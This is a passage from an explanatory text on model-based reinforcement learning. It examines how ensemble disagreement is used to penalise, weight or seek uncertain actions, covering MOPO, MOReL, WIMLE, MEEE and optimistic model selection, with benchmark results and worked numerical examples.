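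Only new observations can show whether agreement indicates accuracy in a particular ensemble. A designer can carry out some of the actions whose outcomes the members agree on most and measure the prediction errors. The planner that will use the models should choose these actions, since Vakalis's results show that testing the usual actions reveals little about unusual ones. The designer has to repeat the test as the policy changes.

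An action can be unsafe even when the models agree on an accurate prediction of its result. If every model correctly predicts that a robot will hit a wall, their disagreement is zero. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) measured how closely disagreement about the next step follows the risk of collision for a simulated robot that can't observe its whole surroundings. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Disagreement was highest in open areas far from any obstacle, while the warnings from a separate network trained to predict collisions were strongest just before contact.

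## Does acting on disagreement improve decisions?

An agent that can't collect new data may do better to avoid actions on which its models disagree, because it can't find out which model is right. An agent that can collect data may instead try those actions to find out. Either agent can also give uncertain predictions less weight when it learns from them. All of these approaches have improved results in experiments, but the measure of uncertainty often included more than disagreement, and other settings sometimes affected the results as much.

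### Penalising uncertain actions

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings. If its model overrates an action, the agent can't try the action and correct the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model predicts a reward of 3 for trotting and 5 for galloping, with u = 0.1 for trotting and u = 1 for galloping. If λ = 3, the penalised rewards are 2.7 and 2, so the agent trots. But if u comes from disagreement and all the members make the same mistake about galloping, u might be 0.1 for galloping too. Its penalised reward would then be 4.7, and the penalty would not stop the agent from galloping.

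The method rests on an exact formula for how far a model misjudges a policy:

predicted return − real return = γ × expected discounted sum of G(s, a).

The sum runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. G is the average real value of the next states the model predicts, minus that of the states that would actually follow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a model that misplaces a share u of the probability has a G of at most u/(1 − γ). With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalised return therefore cannot exceed the real one.

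Yu and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest penalised return earns, in the real environment, at least the return of any other policy minus 2λ times the total u that the other policy collects in the model. The model should be accurate in the situations the recordings cover, so the agent should do about as well as the policy that made the recordings, or better.

The guarantee holds only if u never underestimates the error, and it prescribes a severe penalty. For γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, which is almost the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and set u to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

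MOPO's original penalty depends only on the variances the ensemble members predict, so it would be the same whether their mean predictions were identical or far apart. It therefore doesn't measure disagreement, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes penalties in MOPO's style as typically based on ensemble disagreement.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO is essentially MBPO with the penalty added, so comparing the two shows what the penalty contributes. MOPO scored higher on 11 of 12 data sets and averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO. The exception was a Hopper data set that included expert behaviour, where MBPO scored 56.0 and MOPO 23.7, while a network trained to copy the recorded actions scored 111.9. The theorem covers any policy that stays where the model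 is accurate, which a policy copied from the data should do. MOPO's much lower score than the copying network therefore suggests that the practical penalty is a poor substitute for the theoretical one.

The penalty also helped on tasks that the recordings didn't show. In one task, Half Cheetah had to learn to jump as well as run, using recordings of it running. The return was 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it, while the best recorded episode would have earned 1,809. In the other task, Ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using recordings of it running straight ahead. It earned 2,531 with the penalty, slightly more than the best recording, and 14 without the penalty.

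In two preliminary offline tests, MBPO did much better than SAC both with and without an ensemble, so the basic advantage of using a model didn't require an ensemble.

### Stopping at the edge of what is known

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement itself, and more strictly. For every imagined step, the agent calculates the largest difference between the predictions of any two of its four models. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can't leave and where every step has a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty like theirs lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the rollout.

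In the theoretical version, the agent treats an action as known only if the model provably misplaces no more than a share α of the probability. The predicted return can then exceed the real one by at most

2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward, apart from any error in the predicted starting states. The cost of this caution depends on how soon a good policy would need to do something unknown. If it first does so after T steps, the agent may lose up to

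2R/(1 − γ) × γᵀ.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −100 to 100. The possible loss is 121 if the best policy leaves the known region after 50 steps, but only 1.3 if it leaves after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case, because no method can learn what the recordings don't contain.

Without HALT, the MOReL agent often learned a policy as good as those of the best model-free methods. But on Hopper, Half Cheetah and Walker, its real performance soon deteriorated as training continued, a sign of model exploitation. With HALT, performance improved almost steadily, and the predicted return never greatly exceeded the real one. This is direct evidence that acting on disagreement can prevent exploitation, at least in these simulations.

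Caution didn't make up for poor data. On Ant, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount from an untrained one.

### Which penalty works best?

MOPO and MOReL differ in their training methods and settings as well as their measure of uncertainty. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared the measures under the same conditions. They trained policies without any penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then repeated these policies' imagined steps in the simulator to measure the model's errors. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and these errors.

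| Measure | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the members' combined prediction | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted randomness (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first measure includes both the spread of the members' means and the variances they predict. It did slightly better than MOReL's measure, which contains only disagreement, and MOPO's, which contains none. The three probably performed similarly in part because these simulations are deterministic, so any randomness a network predicts is a sign of model uncertainty. In a random environment, MOPO's measure would also penalise harmless randomness.

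When a designer adds models, the standard deviation also changes less than the measures that take a maximum, so λ needs less adjustment.

Lu and colleagues also found that the measures detect large model errors better than they detect unfamiliar data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard deviation scored 0.90 at identifying the 10% of imagined steps with the largest errors and 0.79 at identifying the 10% farthest from the recordings. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why the approach works, since an agent can learn from unfamiliar steps that the model still predicts well.

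The settings mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. MOPO's rollouts were at most five steps long. Lu and colleagues found that errors along a rollout often came in short spikes, after which the predictions could recover, so a strong penalty on the spikes can make longer rollouts useful. With 20-step rollouts, the standard deviation as the penalty and automatic adjustment of λ, they averaged 49.0 on the 12 D4RL data sets, compared with 34.2 in their own run of MOPO. Because they changed all three settings together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

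A search for the best settings on each data set raised the average to 65.2. On one Hopper data set, it chose 42-step rollouts and a λ of 37, and the score rose from 17 to 69. The search chose the standard deviation or variance for nine data sets, MOPO's measure for three and MOReL's for none. But such a search needs a way to score each setting, and an offline agent is supposed to do without real trials. Lu and colleagues hope that future methods can judge policies from recordings alone. Until then, the 49.0 is a better guide to what a designer could achieve in practice.

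These tests all took place in simulation. RWM-U, the model of a four-legged robot whose disagreement Singh found to be far too small but well ranked, comes from work on real robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a penalty on epistemic uncertainty with PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy, and reports success on hardware. A system can evidently work even when its disagreement is the wrong size, perhaps because λ makes up for some of the error. Measuring how much the penalty contributed to this success requires a comparison with the same policy trained with λ = 0.

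### What happens when the model is perfect?

Offline agents can fail even with a perfect model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which left no error to penalise, so the penalty was zero. The methods that rely on such penalties then failed completely on most of the environments.

The paper attributes this to what it calls the edge-of-reach problem. Short rollouts can lead to wrong value estimates even if every prediction is correct. The last state of a rollout helps determine the value of the step before it, but the rollout contains no action from that last state to learn from. If some states only ever appear last, nothing corrects the agent's initial guess of their value.

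Suppose a state has a true value of 10, but the agent estimates it at 100. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent values the step leading there at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 instead of 10.9, so the policy learns to go there. An agent with access to the real environment would discover the error by visiting the state and getting a lower return than predicted, but an offline agent collects no new data that could reveal it.

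In a learned model, the states that appear only at the end of rollouts may also tend to be the farthest from the recordings, where the models disagree. A penalty on disagreement could then lower these states' inflated values, even though model error didn't inflate them. This would explain how penalties can help with a learned model while the same methods fail with a perfect one. Longer rollouts leave fewer states that the agent reaches only at the last step, which may be another reason they helped in Lu and colleagues' tests.

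Given this result, a higher score with a disagreement penalty is weak evidence that the penalty worked by avoiding model errors. Model exploitation may still matter, since a learned model can suffer from both problems.

### When caution costs too much

A penalty can also make an agent give up a good opportunity. Suppose trotting is known to earn 3 per step, while one model predicts that galloping earns 5 and the other predicts 2. The average prediction for galloping is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With λ = 1, the penalised reward for galloping is 2, so the agent always trots and earns 300 in 100 steps.

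If both models are equally likely to be right, a better plan is to gallop for one step to find out the reward. If the reward is 5, the agent keeps galloping and earns 500. If it is 2, the agent returns to trotting and earns 299. The average is about 400. Averaging over the models without a penalty can therefore be better than pessimism if the policy can adapt during an episode, somewhat as the policies in MB-MPO do.

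The plan depends on at least one of the models being roughly right. If galloping would make the robot fall and neither model predicts this, the single trial could end the episode. Errors that both models share are as dangerous for this approach as for a penalty.

Comparisons of agents with and without MOPO's penalty or MOReL's HALT state favour some caution. But the policies didn't adapt to what the agents discovered, so the comparisons don't test the plan in the example.

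A method can also be cautious without measuring disagreement. COMBO, a later method that Lu and colleagues compare with their own, ignores model uncertainty and instead keeps its value estimates deliberately low. It averaged 64.1 on the 12 data sets, close to the 65.2 of Lu and colleagues' best penalties and the 64.4 that Kidambi and colleagues report for MOReL, though MOReL used a newer version of the data with better recordings. Lu and colleagues say it is unclear whether COMBO's advantage over earlier methods came from those methods' poor uncertainty estimates, from implementation details or from a weakness of penalties in general.

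### Trusting some imagined data more than others

An agent that still collects real data can be less cautious, because a bad policy soon produces recordings that correct the model. The main risk is that poor imagined data will slow down or mislead its training. One solution, which *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* applies to MBPO, is to stop a rollout when the predictions become too uncertain. Infoprop, a 2025 method by Frauenknecht and colleagues, estimates how much model error has corrupted the rollout so far and stops it on that basis.

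*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole rollout and gives its uncertain steps less weight. The agent has seven networks, and each takes a random numerical code along with the state and action, so it can predict several different outcomes. During training, a network makes several predictions for each recorded step, and training moves only the closest one towards the recorded outcome. The network can therefore learn to predict each of the two paths around the obstacle in the earlier example from different codes, instead of predicting their average.

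The agent then measures the standard deviation σ over all the predictions of all the networks. When it trains its value function, it multiplies the squared temporal-difference error of each imagined step by

w = 1/(σ + 1).

A step with σ = 0 has a weight of 1, and a step with σ = 4 has a weight of 0.2. Real steps always have a weight of 1. Uncertain steps have less influence on learning, but their rewards don't change, so the agent has no incentive to avoid them.

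Aghabozorgi and colleagues support this with two theorems. They prove that positive weights that depend only on the state and action don't change the values an ideal value function would learn. They also prove that, for value functions linear in fixed features, weights proportional to 1/σ² give the estimate with the lowest variance among unbiased linear ones. The rule they use, 1/(σ + 1), keeps the weights in the same order but reduces them more gently as σ grows.

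Both theorems concern random error, and the second requires errors that average zero. If all the networks overestimate a value by the same amount, lower weights can't correct the error without real data. For example, if the real data for an action gives an average target of 10 and an equal number of imagined steps gives 14, the agent learns a value of 12 with equal weights. With a weight of 0.25 on the imagined steps, it learns (10 + 0.25 × 14)/1.25 = 10.8. If there is no real data for the action, it learns 14 whatever the weight. The weighting therefore reduces a shared error only if the networks are uncertain and the agent has real experience of the action.

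Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested the agent, also called WIMLE, on 40 simulated control tasks, usually with ten runs of a million real steps each. On HumanoidBench, a humanoid robot benchmark, it solved 8 of 14 tasks, compared with 5 for SimbaV2 and 4 for BRO, two strong model-free methods. On the Control Suite's humanoid-running task, they report that it was over 50% more sample-efficient than its strongest competitor. On a set of tasks with simulated muscles, it only matched the best methods, which were already close to the maximum score. The comparisons also included DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, so WIMLE is recent evidence that a leading agent can use an ensemble of environment models.

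The ablations used five runs of the humanoid running task. When Aghabozorgi and colleagues set every weight to 1, the agent learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than a version without a model. Lengthening the rollouts from one step to four and then six improved performance, and eight steps did not substantially hurt it. Performance was much worse when they kept the weighting but replaced the networks with simpler networks that predict a single bell curve. The simpler networks' weights stayed almost flat during training, while WIMLE's rose as it collected more data.

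Uncertainty weighting therefore made a clear difference on this task, but only when the models could estimate their uncertainty well. Like Lu and colleagues' best measure, σ combines disagreement between networks with the randomness each network predicts, so the ablations don't show how much disagreement contributes. Aghabozorgi and colleagues also chose the rollout length separately for each task. They report that Infoprop isn't competitive on complex tasks such as humanoid running, but Infoprop and their agent differ in more than how they use uncertainty, so this doesn't show that weighting rollouts is better than cutting them short.

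### Seeking disagreement in order to learn

An exploring agent can treat uncertainty as a bonus instead of a penalty. An older approach rewards the agent for prediction error, on the assumption that it learns from surprising outcomes, but some outcomes stay surprising no matter how often the agent sees them.

Suppose the distance a robot slides on a patch of loose gravel varies randomly with a variance of 1. After n visits, a model that predicts the average slide so far has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n on the next visit. This is still 1.01 after 100 visits, so an agent that seeks prediction error will keep returning to the gravel. If several models each learn from n separate visits, the variance among their predictions is only 1/n. This falls to 0.01 after 100 visits each, so an agent that seeks disagreement moves on.

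Pathak and colleagues (2019) used disagreement between models as an exploration bonus. Because disagreement doesn't depend on the real outcome, the agent can also use it to choose actions it expects to be informative.

Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, point out that an agent that seeks only disagreement wastes time on unfamiliar states that have no value for its task. Their agent, MEEE, adds small random changes to the action its policy suggests, and from the resulting candidates picks the one with the highest

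estimated value + λ × disagreement.

MEEE uses the same disagreement V, the variance of the models' mean predictions, to reduce the weight of imagined data. The weight is 0.5 + 1/(1 + e^(TV)), where T is a setting. It equals 1 when the models agree and falls towards 0.5 as disagreement grows. The agent seeks out uncertain actions in the real environment but gives less weight to the models' predictions about them when learning. Yao and colleagues report that MEEE outperformed SAC and MBPO on simulated robots. Since MEEE differs from MBPO in both exploration and weighting, that comparison alone can't show which change helped.

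Exploration by disagreement may not uncover an error that all the models share, because the bonus gives the agent no reason to try an action when the models agree on its outcome. Prediction error would expose the mistake, but only after the agent had tried the action for some other reason. In Berger and colleagues' tests of latent models, disagreement fell along imagined rollouts while the error grew, so an agent that plans several steps ahead in such a model might underestimate how much it could learn from a distant state.

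### Choosing the most favourable model

Another way to explore is to believe whichever model makes the most favourable prediction. The agent then tries an action if any model rates it highly. If the model is right, the agent earns the reward, and if it is wrong, the agent gains data that corrects it. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this strategy by splitting the agent's loss into two parts:

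best possible return − actual return = (best possible return − predicted return) + (predicted return − actual return).

If the agent is optimistic enough, its predicted return is at least as high as the best possible return, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The second bracket is the overestimate, which has to stay small. Adding models makes it more likely that at least one predicts a high enough return, but also increases the overestimate. With errors spread evenly between −1 and +1, as in the earlier example of the ten worthless actions, the highest of three models' predictions is too high by 0.5 on average, and the highest of ten by 0.82.

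The problem is worse when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose four models have errors between −0.1 and +0.1, and a fifth has errors between −1 and +1. The fifth makes the highest prediction about 47% of the time, whereas choosing a model at random would select it 20% of the time.

Pacchiano and colleagues observed the same effect in a version of MBPO that, for each imagined step, uses the highest predicted reward and the next state with the highest estimated value. It most often selected the models whose predictions were farthest from the average, and these models were also the least accurate. To limit this effect, Pacchiano and colleagues excluded any model whose expected return was too far from the ensemble's mean. The table gives the number of real steps, averaged over ten runs, that the agent needed to learn to balance a pendulum.

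| Limit on distance from the mean | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,775 | 5,850 |
| Wide (5) | 2,000 | 2,575 | 3,225 |
| Narrow (0.1) | 1,850 | 2,350 | 3,300 |

Without a limit, going from three models to ten nearly tripled the time needed to learn. Either limit removed much of the harm, but adding models still slowed learning. ME-TRPO, which draws its models at random, had the opposite result. With three models and a suitable limit, the optimistic agent compared well with MBPO, which uses seven, on the pendulum, Hopper and Half Cheetah. Pacchiano and colleagues don't claim that it beats the best agents that choose models at random.
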